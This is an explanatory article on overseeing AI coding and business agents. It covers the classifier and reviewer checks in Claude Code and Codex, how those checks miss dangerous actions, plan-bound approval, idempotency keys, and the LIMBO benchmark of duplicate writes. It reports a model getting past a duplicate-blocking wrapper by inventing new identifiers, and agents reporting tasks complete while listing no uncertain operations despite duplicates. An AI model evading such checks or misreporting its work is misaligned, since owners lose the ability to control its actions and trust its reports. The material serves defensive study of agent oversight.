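Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which Claude can read files and edit those in the project without a check. A classifier model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external services, before they run.

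The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision. But if the agent proposes to delete a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it invented.

The check works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly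 be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The check uses some extra tokens, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says it may slightly increase cost and delay.

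### How Codex's automatic review differs

Codex has a separate reviewer agent that reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a command that has to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include calls to MCP tools whose annotations or settings require approval. The agent doesn't review anything the sandbox already permits, so if the owner has allowed network access to the payment service, a script may make a mistaken charge without review.

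The Codex reviewer has more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up, though it rarely does. After a refusal, Codex has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. After the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer approach four times and asked the user three times. The user can override a refusal, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

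The published error rates come from very different tests:

| Check and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, one planted command each | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, real use at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Not reported |
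| Codex review, requests that users had approved | Not reported | 0.9% |

The ambiguous tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks with a clear goal but a vague target, scope or level of risk. The table covers only the actions the classifier judged. The overall miss rate was 81.0%, partly because more than a third of the changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since that test in April, but the result is still a good reason to give precise instructions. "Remove the 12 test accounts I created today" gives a classifier much more to check against than "clean up old customers".

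Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That is consistent with the experiment, which showed that auto mode does better than people who have stopped reading but did not show that it does better than a careful reviewer.

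### Approving a script is not approving its requests

The ticket rule above runs when the agent updates a ticket with its own tool. If the agent instead writes and runs a Python script that updates 500 tickets, AgentSpec registers only one event, the script run. The owner would need a separate rule for scripts, or a check in the proxy, which receives each update as a separate request.

Anthropic's classifier is supposed to assess the contents of a script the agent has written as well as the command that starts it. But a script's effects also depend on the data it runs on. A loop over "inactive customers" might change three records one day and 4,000 another.

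*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that checks a command's effects after running it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If the model approves the changes, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

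In one case, a user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, which would also drop three tables. Auto mode allowed this. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a routine command also destroyed a file, and on harmless versions of the same tasks. Caper blocked the damaging command in 84.3% of the destructive tasks and blocked a harmless command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without the report, the same model blocked a command in 61.8% of the harmless versions. The median decision took about three seconds, and running commands in the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

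Caper can't restore an external service to a snapshot, so if the trial run charges a card, the charge stands. Wu and colleagues suggest sending requests for external services to a proxy that records them and returns placeholder answers, but a script may behave differently when it gets real answers. For these services, it is safer to preview the changes without making any, and then make them in a separate run.

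### Updating 4,000 customer records

Suppose the coffee shop moves its deliveries from Monday to Tuesday. Its database holds 4,600 customers, of whom 4,000 are active subscribers and 600 have canceled. The agent writes a script to update the delivery day, and the owner runs it in stages:

1. **Dry run.** The script works out every change and saves a plan listing each customer's ID, old value and new value. It prints the total, a count for each kind of change and ten randomly chosen examples, but changes nothing.
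2. **Approval.** The owner compares the plan with what they expected and approves that exact plan.
3. **First batch.** A separate program, the runner, applies the first ten changes and stops.
4. **Verification.** The owner reads those ten records back from the database and checks that no customer received an unexpected email.
5. **The rest.** The runner applies the remaining 3,990 changes. It stops if it is about to change a record outside the plan or a 4,001st record.

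The first dry run reports 4,600 changes because the script doesn't exclude canceled customers. The owner knows there are only 4,000 subscribers and rejects the plan. The ten examples might not have revealed this mistake, because every line would read "Monday to Tuesday".

Small samples also miss rare errors. If 40 of the 4,000 changes were wrong, ten random examples would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. The counts are more useful here because if 40 customers had arranged Wednesday deliveries, the line "Wednesday to Tuesday: 40" would stand out.

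The dry run should use a database login that can only read. The agent writes the code for the dry-run option, and a mistake in it could send real updates. With a read-only login, the database would reject them.

The first batch can reveal effects that the preview leaves out, such as an automatic email to each customer whose delivery day changes. Ten people would then get an unexpected message instead of 4,000. The cap guards against errors in the runner, such as a loop that continues past the end of the plan. The cap should count records rather than attempts.

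### Binding the approval to the plan

If the owner approved the script instead of the plan, the script would search for customers again when it ran. It could then select different records from those in the preview, even if nobody had edited the code. The agent might also accidentally change the selection while fixing a small bug after the approval.

To avoid running a plan that has changed since the owner approved it, the runner can compute a fingerprint of the plan at approval. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. The runner computes the fingerprint again before starting and stops if the two don't match. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the runner or the stored fingerprint.

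The summary the owner approves also has to come from the plan. If the agent writes its own description, the owner may approve "update active subscribers" when the file lists all 4,600 customers. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the action as recorded by a trusted monitor instead of the agent's paraphrase, and checking the action again if its arguments change after review.

### When the world changes after the preview

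The owner approves the plan in the evening and runs it the next morning. Overnight, 12 subscribers cancel and 5 switch to Friday deliveries. The plan still matches its fingerprint, but 17 of its changes are now wrong.

The runner can deal with this by using conditional updates, as suggested earlier for tickets:

```
UPDATE customers SET delivery_day = 'Tuesday'
WHERE id = 318 AND delivery_day = 'Monday' AND status = 'active';
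```

If customer 318 has canceled or chosen another day, this command changes nothing, and the runner records the skip. The database tests the conditions and makes the change in one step, so the record can't change in between. If the runner skips more than, say, 40 customers, it should stop so that the owner can approve a new plan. Customers who joined overnight aren't in the old plan, so they also need a new one.

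*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to everything an agent relied on. Its example is an agent that orders supplies after reading the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these can change while the agent is working. The system records each input and checks that all of them still hold as it commits the order. A less strict version accepts some changes if the order is still valid under the current data and policy. The prototype prevented every error the researchers introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit.

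Such a system can check only the inputs it has recorded. If the roaster decides overnight to keep Monday deliveries after all, the customer database won't show it. The owner's approval should therefore expire after a few hours, and the runner should check before each batch that the owner hasn't withdrawn it.

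## Making repeated requests harmless

An owner can approve the right charge and still not know what to do when the request gets no reply. Suppose the coffee shop's billing job asks Stripe to charge a subscriber $20, and the connection times out 30 seconds later. Any of these may have happened:

- The network lost the request, so the charge never took place.
- The charge took place, but the network lost the reply.
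- The request is still in flight, perhaps waiting in a queue, and will take effect later. This is a late commit.
- The service carried out only part of the request. A single charge can't be half done, but a request to add 100 database rows can stop after 50.

A server error, like a timeout, doesn't show whether the request took effect. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the result of an HTTP 500 response as indeterminate, because the request may have had side effects despite the error.

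Li adds that a service can carry out one request twice. This can happen when the network or a queue delivers the same request more than once, which is called redelivery. The client may receive an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to investigate.

### What retrying and giving up cost

Suppose the job attempts 1,000 charges and 20 time out, 10 of them after the charge has already gone through. If the job retries all 20 and the retries succeed, 10 customers pay twice. If it retries none of them, 10 customers are never charged. The other 990 pay once in both cases.

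According to Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once or at least once. A program achieves "at most once" by giving up instead of retrying, and aims for "at least once" by retrying blindly. Charging each customer exactly once is harder because the program has to act before it can confirm what happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) traces both duplicated and missing effects to this lack of confirmation.

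### How retries multiply

Several layers of software may retry the same charge without any record of each other's attempts. Stripe's example settings allow its client library two automatic retries, so one call to the library can produce three attempts. A framework that runs the job may make that call up to three times. If the model then reads the error and runs the tool again, the total can reach 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 attempts.

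The total depends on whether each setting counts attempts or retries. If the layers allowed three, three and two retries after the first attempt, the total would be 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 attempts.

If a service keeps working for several minutes while its replies fail to get through, all 18 attempts could charge the card, though most timeouts won't produce nearly that many charges. The keys that Stripe's library generates only partly solve this. The library uses one key for its own retries, but the framework and the model together make six separate calls, each with a new key, so the customer could still pay six times. If the billing program supplies the same key to all 18 attempts, the customer pays once.

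Retries made by the software that carries out the model's calls also don't appear in the model's context. When Li turned on automatic retries like those in many client libraries, the share of tasks completed with every effect happening exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A deployer can keep retries at different layers from multiplying by allowing only one layer to retry.

Some frameworks retry by default. For example, an AWS toolkit reruns an interrupted step unless the developer chooses otherwise. AWS recommends the "at most once" setting for card charges, one-off text messages and requests to services where repeats aren't safe. That setting prevents the framework from causing duplicates, but the 10 customers who weren't billed still won't be.

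Many libraries also lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random amount to it. These delays don't prevent a second charge, but Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that they keep thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment and overwhelming a server that is already in trouble.

### Why checking first is not enough

A careful agent checks whether a charge exists before sending it again. This works well when the network has lost only the reply and the service's list of charges is up to date. However, Li proves that checking cannot guarantee exactly one effect if a write may commit late and the maximum delay is unknown.

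In the argument's "lost" world, the network drops the request. In its "late" world, the request waits in a queue and takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it, the delay Li used in most of the late-commit tests.

| Time | Lost world | Late world | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request disappears | The request enters a queue | Nothing |
| 30 s | No charge | No charge yet | A timeout |
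| 35 s | No charge | No charge yet | An empty list of charges |
| 40 s | The retry charges the card | The retry charges the card | "Charge succeeded" |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The original request charges the card | Nothing |
| Result | One charge | Two charges | |

Until 90 seconds have passed, the agent receives the same information whether the first charge failed or succeeded. Retrying at 40 seconds is correct if the charge failed, but causes a double charge if it succeeded.

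Waiting longer before retrying doesn't solve the problem. Let a policy be any rule that chooses the agent's next action from the information the agent has received so far. Suppose a policy ensures that, in the lost world, the customer is always charged within some time T after the timeout. Let λ (lambda) be the read lag, the time a completed write takes to appear in the service's list. Consider a late world in which the original request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout.

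1. In the lost world, the customer gets charged only if the agent sends the request again. The policy must therefore do so within time T.
2. In the late world, the original charge hasn't happened by then, so it can't appear in anything the agent reads.
3. The agent has therefore received the same information in both worlds up to the moment of the retry.
4. The policy depends only on that information, so the agent retries in the late world too.
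5. The original request then takes effect, and the customer has paid twice.

A policy that waits longer before retrying has a larger T, but it still causes a double charge if the delay is longer than T. A policy that never retries avoids the double charge, but if the request was lost, the customer is never charged. A better model can't solve this, because the missing information isn't available to any client.

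One of Li's recorded runs closely matches the case where the original request takes effect late. Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn, and the request timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. It reported the task as completed, and the original post appeared at 90 seconds.

### Why a stable key is enough

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know whether an earlier request took effect. Li proves that a simple policy then works in every case. The agent sends the request with a key and resends it with the same key until the service acknowledges it.

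The card is charged at most once because every copy of the request has the same key, and the service acts on each key at most once. This covers retries, redelivered copies and an original that arrives late. The card is charged at least once because the client keeps sending the request until the service confirms the charge. In the table above, the retry would still charge the card at 40 seconds. When the original arrived at 90 seconds, the service would already have used its key and would not charge the card again.

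The proof depends on several conditions, some of which Li states and some of which are implicit in "at most once":

1. The service carries out each key at most once, even if two copies arrive at the same moment. It has to claim the key in a single step, because two copies could otherwise both find it unused.
2. It saves the key and the effect together. If it charged the card and crashed before saving the key, a retry would charge the card again.
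3. It answers a repeated request with the original outcome, so that the client can learn that the charge succeeded.
4. If a batch stops halfway, a repeat with the same key continues from that point.
5. It keeps the key until no copy of the request can still arrive.
6. It eventually replies. Otherwise the client never gets its acknowledgement.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn the same reasoning into a rule for a single decision. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that the original key prevents a second effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty read-back alone satisfies neither condition. They calculated how many effects each choice produces in three situations that look identical to the agent:

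| Agent's choice | Original failed | Original still in flight | Original done but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, without retrying | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original idempotency key produces exactly one effect every time. A retry with a different key also does so if the original request failed, so a test that checks only the result could reward an agent for a lucky guess.

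### Keys that fail

A program can send a key with every request and still charge people twice, or fail to charge them at all. The most common mistake is to create the key inside the retry loop:

```
# Wrong: each attempt has its own key
for attempt in range(3):
    if charge(customer, 2000, key=random_key()):
        break

# Right: one key for the intended charge
key = "monthly-charge:sub-318:2026-12"
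for attempt in range(3):
    if charge(customer, 2000, key=key):
        break
```

If a program creates a new idempotency key each time it retries a payment, the service can't tell the retry from a new charge. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* says key generation is "where most teams go wrong" and warns against using timestamps or random identifiers created at retry time. A random key is fine if the program creates it once and reuses it for each retry.

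Adding a key only after the first attempt fails doesn't help either, because the original request may still be in progress without one. Redelivery is another reason to include the key from the start, since a request may be delivered again without any error to prompt a retry.

Models also make these mistakes, as programmers do. In Li's tests, agents created a new key for two late-commit retries, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate. None of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key caused one.

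In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tested a wrapper that blocked repeated work when the model reused an operation's identifier. In a 17-case pilot with a small local model, gpt-oss-20b, the wrapper reported a conflict three times, and each time the model got past it by inventing a new identifier. Ordinary code should therefore create the identifier and attach it to the request, replacing any identifier the model supplies.

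#### Hashing the arguments

A program can instead calculate the key from the request, for example by hashing the customer, amount and description. The same request then always produces the same key, even after a crash. But if a customer places two separate orders for the same $20 bag of coffee on the same day, both payments have the same arguments and therefore the same key. The service treats the second payment as a retry and returns the first payment's success message, so the shop ships two bags and gets paid for one.

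Trofimov and Novikov estimated how often this would matter by replaying recorded runs of coding agents in simulated apps, mostly shopping apps. Keys made from the arguments would have matched at least 96 of 113 duplicated writes, but also at least 250 repeated writes that the tasks required. For instance, an agent may need to add the same product again after emptying a cart.

An argument hash can also miss a genuine retry. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, on the software blog tianpan.co, points out that a model writes a new request when it retries and may reword the description or round a number differently. Any such change produces a new key and allows a second charge.

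AWS suggests creating the idempotency key by hashing the workflow's ID, the type of task and the request body together. Identical payments in different workflows then get different keys, but two identical payments of the same type in one workflow would still get the same key. Rewording the body would also still change the key.

#### Adding the time

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, include the time in their formula:

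```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The timestamp bucket is a period, such as an hour, in which every moment has the same value. Because the value changes in the next period, a customer can make the same purchase again later. But if the program recalculated the key for a retry, a charge first sent at 10:59:50 and retried at 11:00:20 would get two different keys with hourly buckets. For retries 30 seconds after the first attempt, this would happen about once in 120 cases with hourly buckets and once in 10 with five-minute buckets.

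Longer time buckets make a retry less likely to cross a boundary and get a new key, but they also merge more purchases that the customer intended to make separately. Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm avoids the boundary problem during normal operation because it receives one key and uses it for every attempt. The problem can still occur when a program restarts and recalculates the key. If a replacement agent with a different ID takes over, the key changes even within the same hour.

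### Naming the intended action

A good key identifies what the owner wants to happen once. For the monthly job, that is one charge for one subscriber for one month, so the key can be `monthly-charge:sub-318:2026-12`. This key stays the same if the program restarts or the model rewords the description, but January's charge gets a different one. For purchases, the shop can use the order number, so two orders for a bag get different keys. Stripe similarly suggests using the ID of a shopping cart.

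The key must not be too broad. With only `sub-318` as the key, a service that still had December's key would treat January's charge as a repeat. The key also shouldn't contain an email address or other sensitive data, which Stripe advises against.

Some actions have no existing identifier to use as a key. For example, an agent that decides during a task to email a supplier may have no order number. Tianpan.co recommends building the key from the agent's run, the step in its plan and the tool. The key then stays the same if the agent rewords the email, but if the agent plans the same email again at a later step, the key changes and the supplier gets two emails. The run and step identifiers must also stay the same after a restart.

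### Storing the key before sending

Before sending the request, the program should save the key, the exact parameters and the time in its own database and mark the charge as pending. After a crash, it can find every pending charge and resend the same request for each. If it saved this information only after the reply, a crash between the request and the reply would leave it with no record of a charge that might have gone through.

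A program can easily recalculate a key such as `monthly-charge:sub-318:2026-12`, but it still needs the saved record of the first attempt. If the price has changed since then, a retry with the same key and the new price won't match the original request, and Stripe will reject it. The saved time of the first attempt shows whether the service may already have deleted the key. A database rule that each key can appear only once also stops two copies of the job from starting the same charge.

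*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this combination by crashing an agent system or replaying its requests. A version that recorded each action first and sent a stable key to a simulated service repeated no effects in 200 trials. Versions without these protections repeated effects in 117 trials.

Xu then turned off the step that checks the service after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the effect, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A program that finds a pending record therefore has to resolve it by repeating the request with its key or looking up the result.

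### How long Stripe keeps a key

Stripe has two versions of its API, with different rules. Most of its services, including charges, use v1, whose keys can expire after 24 hours, as described earlier. Stripe's instructions for v1 depend on the reply:

| What the program receives | What to do |
|---|---|
| A timeout or dropped connection | Retry with the same key and parameters, within 24 hours of the first attempt |
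| HTTP 409 because the same key is still running | Wait, then retry with the same key |
| HTTP 429, too many requests | Slow down, then retry with the same key |
| HTTP 500 | Look up what happened, and don't use a new key until that is clear |
| No result after 24 hours | Stop retrying with any key, and look up what happened |

The program can look up a charge by retrieving it from Stripe or by using Stripe's event notifications. A person can check the request in Stripe's dashboard. The program should attach its own identifier, such as the order number, to each charge so it can match the charge to its records. If nobody can determine the outcome, Stripe tells the business to contact support before repeating the operation.

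The HTTP 500 row shows why the proof's conditions need checking against a real service. Stripe's v1 API saves the first response once processing has begun, even if it is an error. A retry with the same key returns the saved error, so a program that retries "until acknowledged" could continue all day. The key still prevents a second charge, but the program can't tell from the retries whether the first charge happened.

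Version 2 comes closer to Li's conditions. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, when a client repeats a key within 30 days, Stripe reruns a failed or partly failed request without repeating its side effects. If Stripe can no longer do this, it returns an error that explains why.

Other services keep keys for much less time. Chargebee, a subscription billing company, keeps them for 30 minutes. A request stuck for two hours, the longest delay in Li's tests, would arrive after the key had expired and could cause a second effect. A deployer should therefore find out how long a service keeps keys before deciding how long a program may keep retrying.

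### When the service accepts no key

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. The alternatives below start with those that work no matter how late a request arrives and end with those that depend on finding out whether an earlier request took effect.

#### Conditional writes

Conditional writes, such as the ticket and delivery-day updates described earlier, also protect against late commits. If the first request to resolve an open ticket is delayed and a retry resolves the ticket, the service rejects the delayed request because the ticket is no longer open. A database can likewise reject a second payment record for the same subscriber and month.

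But the condition can become true again. If a colleague reopens the ticket before the delayed request arrives, that request will resolve it a second time. Checking a version number that increases with every change prevents this, because an old number never becomes current again.

#### Setting a value instead of adding to it

Suppose a customer has 40 loyalty points and earns 10 more. Sending "add 10" twice gives the customer 60 points, while sending "set to 50" twice still gives 50. The e-commerce platform Shopify says its update and delete requests are generally idempotent, but it lists exceptions, so each operation needs checking.

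Setting a value is safe to repeat only if nothing else changes the value in between. Suppose a request to set a subscriber's delivery day to Tuesday times out and a retry succeeds. The subscriber then switches to Friday. If the original request arrives after that, it changes the day back to Tuesday.

Li examines this problem in a later paper, *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026). Let A be the old write and B the later one. A delayed copy of A is harmless if

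A; B; A = A; B

This means that running A again after B makes no difference. "Set to Tuesday" fails this test when B is "set to Friday". "Create this record if it doesn't exist" passes when B is another attempt to create it, but fails when B deletes it, because repeating the old request recreates the record. In Li's database tests, a rule that relied on idempotence alone left the wrong data in 5 of 15 runs. A version number solves this problem too.

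#### Reliable read-back

If the write can be neither conditional nor idempotent, the program can check whether the first attempt worked before retrying. The check needs an identifier for the particular action, since finding a $20 charge doesn't prove that this month's charge went through. It also needs an up-to-date source. Stripe's main v1 lists update immediately, but its v2 lists can lag by default.

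Mansoor and colleagues' check returns "done", "not done" or "unknown", and only "not done" permits a retry. It also examines every expected change, because a record can exist while some of its fields are missing. For a half-finished batch, the program should send only the missing rows. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a small risk of duplicates remains without a key, since another request may take effect between the check and the retry.

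#### Waiting out a known limit

An agent can rely on read-back despite late commits if the service guarantees a maximum delay before a request takes effect. Suppose a mail service guarantees that a request takes effect within two minutes of being sent or not at all, and its search of sent mail lags by another two minutes. An agent that searches four minutes after sending the request can trust an empty result. Waiting only for the two-minute search lag isn't enough, because the email may go out during that wait and not yet appear in the search.

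Li tested this with a harness that delayed the check before each retry. When every late request took 90 seconds, assuming a maximum delay of 60 seconds gave exactly-once success in 43% of runs, and assuming 120 seconds gave 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming one hour gave 84%, and the average task took about 50 minutes. With keys available on every write and attached automatically, the exactly-once success rate was 94% and the average task took a minute and a half. Few services publish a maximum delay, so delaying the check is often not an option.

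When a request is delivered more than once and the service reports success, the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate, so reading back the result or waiting doesn't help. Only an idempotency key, a conditional write or a value that is safe to set twice can prevent the duplicate.

#### Asking a person

When the outcome is still unknown, the agent should stop and report which action is uncertain, when it sent the request and what it has checked. Li's simulated operator could always find out what had happened and replied after 15 minutes. The coffee shop's owner may see only the same delayed list as the agent, but can contact the provider or ask a customer whether the receipt arrived.

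If nobody can find out in time whether a request succeeded, the owner has to choose between the risk of repeating the action and the risk of leaving it undone. Resending a receipt is usually reasonable because a duplicate is only a minor annoyance. But retrying a charge could take a customer's money twice, so the owner should leave the bill unpaid until someone can establish what happened to the first charge.

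## What agents do when a request's outcome is unknown

An agent that gets no reply after submitting a charge can check whether it went through, send it again, ask a person or move on. To study this choice, researchers give agents unclear replies from simulated services and record what the agents do next. Only the researchers know whether each request took effect.

The most detailed results come from LIMBO, a benchmark that Li built and used for 25,930 runs, published in September 2026.

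### How LIMBO works

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote 12 kinds of task that use them. In one, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and then emails the finance team. Every task's instructions end with a request that each action happen exactly once.

A run has five steps:

1. LIMBO attaches a fault to one write in the task, such as the second charge.
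2. When the agent sends that write, the service drops, delays, repeats or completes it, depending on the fault, and sends the matching reply.
3. The agent continues with the task and files a final report. Along the way it can wait, query the services or ask a simulated operator for help.
4. Any request still in flight takes effect.
5. A program grades the run from the effect ledger, a complete record of every effect that took place, including any that the agent later undid.

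Eight of the twelve faults, such as a timeout or a batch that stops halfway, leave the outcome unclear. The other four, such as a "too many requests" error, show that the write did not go through. After a timeout, agents' first actions differed as much between repeat runs of the same case as between dropped and completed requests, so the error evidently contained no clue to whether the request had completed.

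LIMBO counts a run as an exactly-once success if every required effect is present at the end, none happened more often than required, and the agent damaged nothing else. It also records ordinary task success, which ignores duplicates.

### Duplicate rates for each fault

Li tested nine models in a minimal harness. The averages below are separate for six frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7) and two weaker ones (GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash). They exclude GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs because of a usage limit.

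| What the agent receives | What happened to the write | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| HTTP 500 error | It took effect despite the error | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it (late commit) | 56% | About 70% |
| Success | It took effect twice (redelivery) | 74% | 75% |

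After a timeout, the frontier models usually checked whether the write had taken effect. If it had, and only the reply was lost, they moved on. The weaker models more often treated an error as proof that the write had failed. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini received an HTTP 500 error after sending an email and immediately sent the email again.

When the request had never run, agents completed the task 99% of the time and caused a duplicate in 0.6% of runs, so the low rate for lost replies doesn't come from agents giving up.

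Checking whether a request succeeded before retrying it doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original request commits after the check. In these late-commit cases, duplicate rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Astra asked the operator about a delayed LinkedIn post instead of publishing it again, and the post appeared only once.

In all 123 runs where the original request committed late and the agent waited at least a minute before resending, the resend caused a duplicate. In nearly all of them, the agent had waited only for the query's documented lag, which is too short when the request itself is still in flight.

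With redelivery, agents see a success message and have no reason to check, and all eight models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%. The other quarter of the writes presumably were not duplicated because they carried a key or were safe to repeat. The duplicate rate therefore mostly reflects the share of writes in LIMBO's tasks that are unprotected.

Agents reported completion in 90% of the 1,279 LIMBO runs with a duplicate. They were asked to list any operations they were unsure about, but in 80% of these runs they reported completion and listed none. An agent could not have known about a duplicate caused by a redelivery, but after a timeout it had at least seen an error worth reporting.

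### Why a misleading check did worse than none

Frontier models duplicated effects more often when they could check a write than when they couldn't. These rates cover the faults in which the write took effect and the agent saw an error:

| Type of write | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| Accepts an idempotency key | 1.5% |
| No key, but appears immediately in a list | 28% |
| No key, and appears in a query only after a delay | 31% |
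| No key and no way to check | 13% |

When the agents had no way to check the outcome, they asked the operator in 87% of runs. When they could run a query, they nearly always did and trusted an empty result, even though the write could still be in flight or not yet visible.

The result depends partly on LIMBO's simulated operator, who always knows what happened. Only one operation, posting to a simulated version of X, had no way to check whether it had succeeded, so the 13% figure reflects a single kind of write. The result is a reason to describe a query's limits to an agent, but not a good reason to take the query away. When Li removed statements about delays from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not help.

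### What raised and lowered the rates

The largest improvement came from changing the services. LIMBO has eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat, and normally only two of them accept an idempotency key. In a second version of the services, all eleven do, and nothing else changes. Four models attached keys in 98% of runs without help from the harness, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9%, and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%.

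Most of the remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key. When the harness attached keys automatically, exactly-once success reached 99%.

Automatic retries in the client cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50% and removed most of the advantage of a better model. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51% and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 48%, because the client had already repeated the write before either model received an error. Task success stayed at 100% and the average simulated time per run fell from 1.7 minutes to 0.7, so a developer who tracked only completion and speed would conclude that the retries had helped.

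Waiting is much slower than using keys, even when the exact time each request will take effect is known. When late commits took between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness with this information achieved 99% exactly-once success but averaged 19.5 minutes per run. Agents that attached keys themselves achieved 92% in less than a minute.

The sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once also made a difference. Li removed it for six models and compared the same runs:

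| Fault | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A check can settle what happened, weaker models | 29% | 51% |
| A check can settle what happened, frontier models | 4% | 7% |
| Late commit, all six models | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery, all six models | 74% | 75% |

The coffee shop's owner can add such a sentence to an agent's instructions for free, and should do so especially with a cheaper model.

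The choice of harness barely changed the duplicate rate, which was 27% to 30% for GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI and 26% for the minimal harness. But Li gave all of them the same introductory instructions and, where possible, restricted them to LIMBO's tools, which removed some of the usual differences between harnesses. The damage from automatic retries shows that the software around the model can matter a great deal.

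### The wrapper that made GPT-6 Sol worse

Li also tested a "guard", a layer of code between the agent and the services. It attaches keys where a service accepts them and checks whether a write took effect before letting the agent repeat it. If no check is possible, it blocks the repeat and recommends asking the operator. It also adds a note to each unclear reply that the outcome is unknown and that the guard will check before allowing an identical retry.

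The guard helped the weakest of the four models in this test, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, whose exactly-once success rate rose from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked on its own, stayed at 77%.

With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in only 3% of late-commit runs, down from 12% without it, and checked and retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in flight, so late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li attributes the change to the guard's note, which apparently led the model to rely on a check that couldn't determine the outcome. A safer note would state that the outcome is unknown without saying that the guard will resolve it.

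### Experiments in which agents retried too readily

In some earlier experiments, agents retried blindly much more often. Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) uses 81 templates for software engineering tasks, each with two versions. The agent sees the same timeout in both versions, but the write took effect in only one. Always retrying therefore duplicates the effect in one version, and never retrying leaves the work undone in the other. According to Li's summary, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun didn't test services whose queries lag, where LIMBO's agents had some of their worst results.

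Mansoor and colleagues tested their verify-before-retry wrapper with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% for customers and from 76% to 20% for invoices. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

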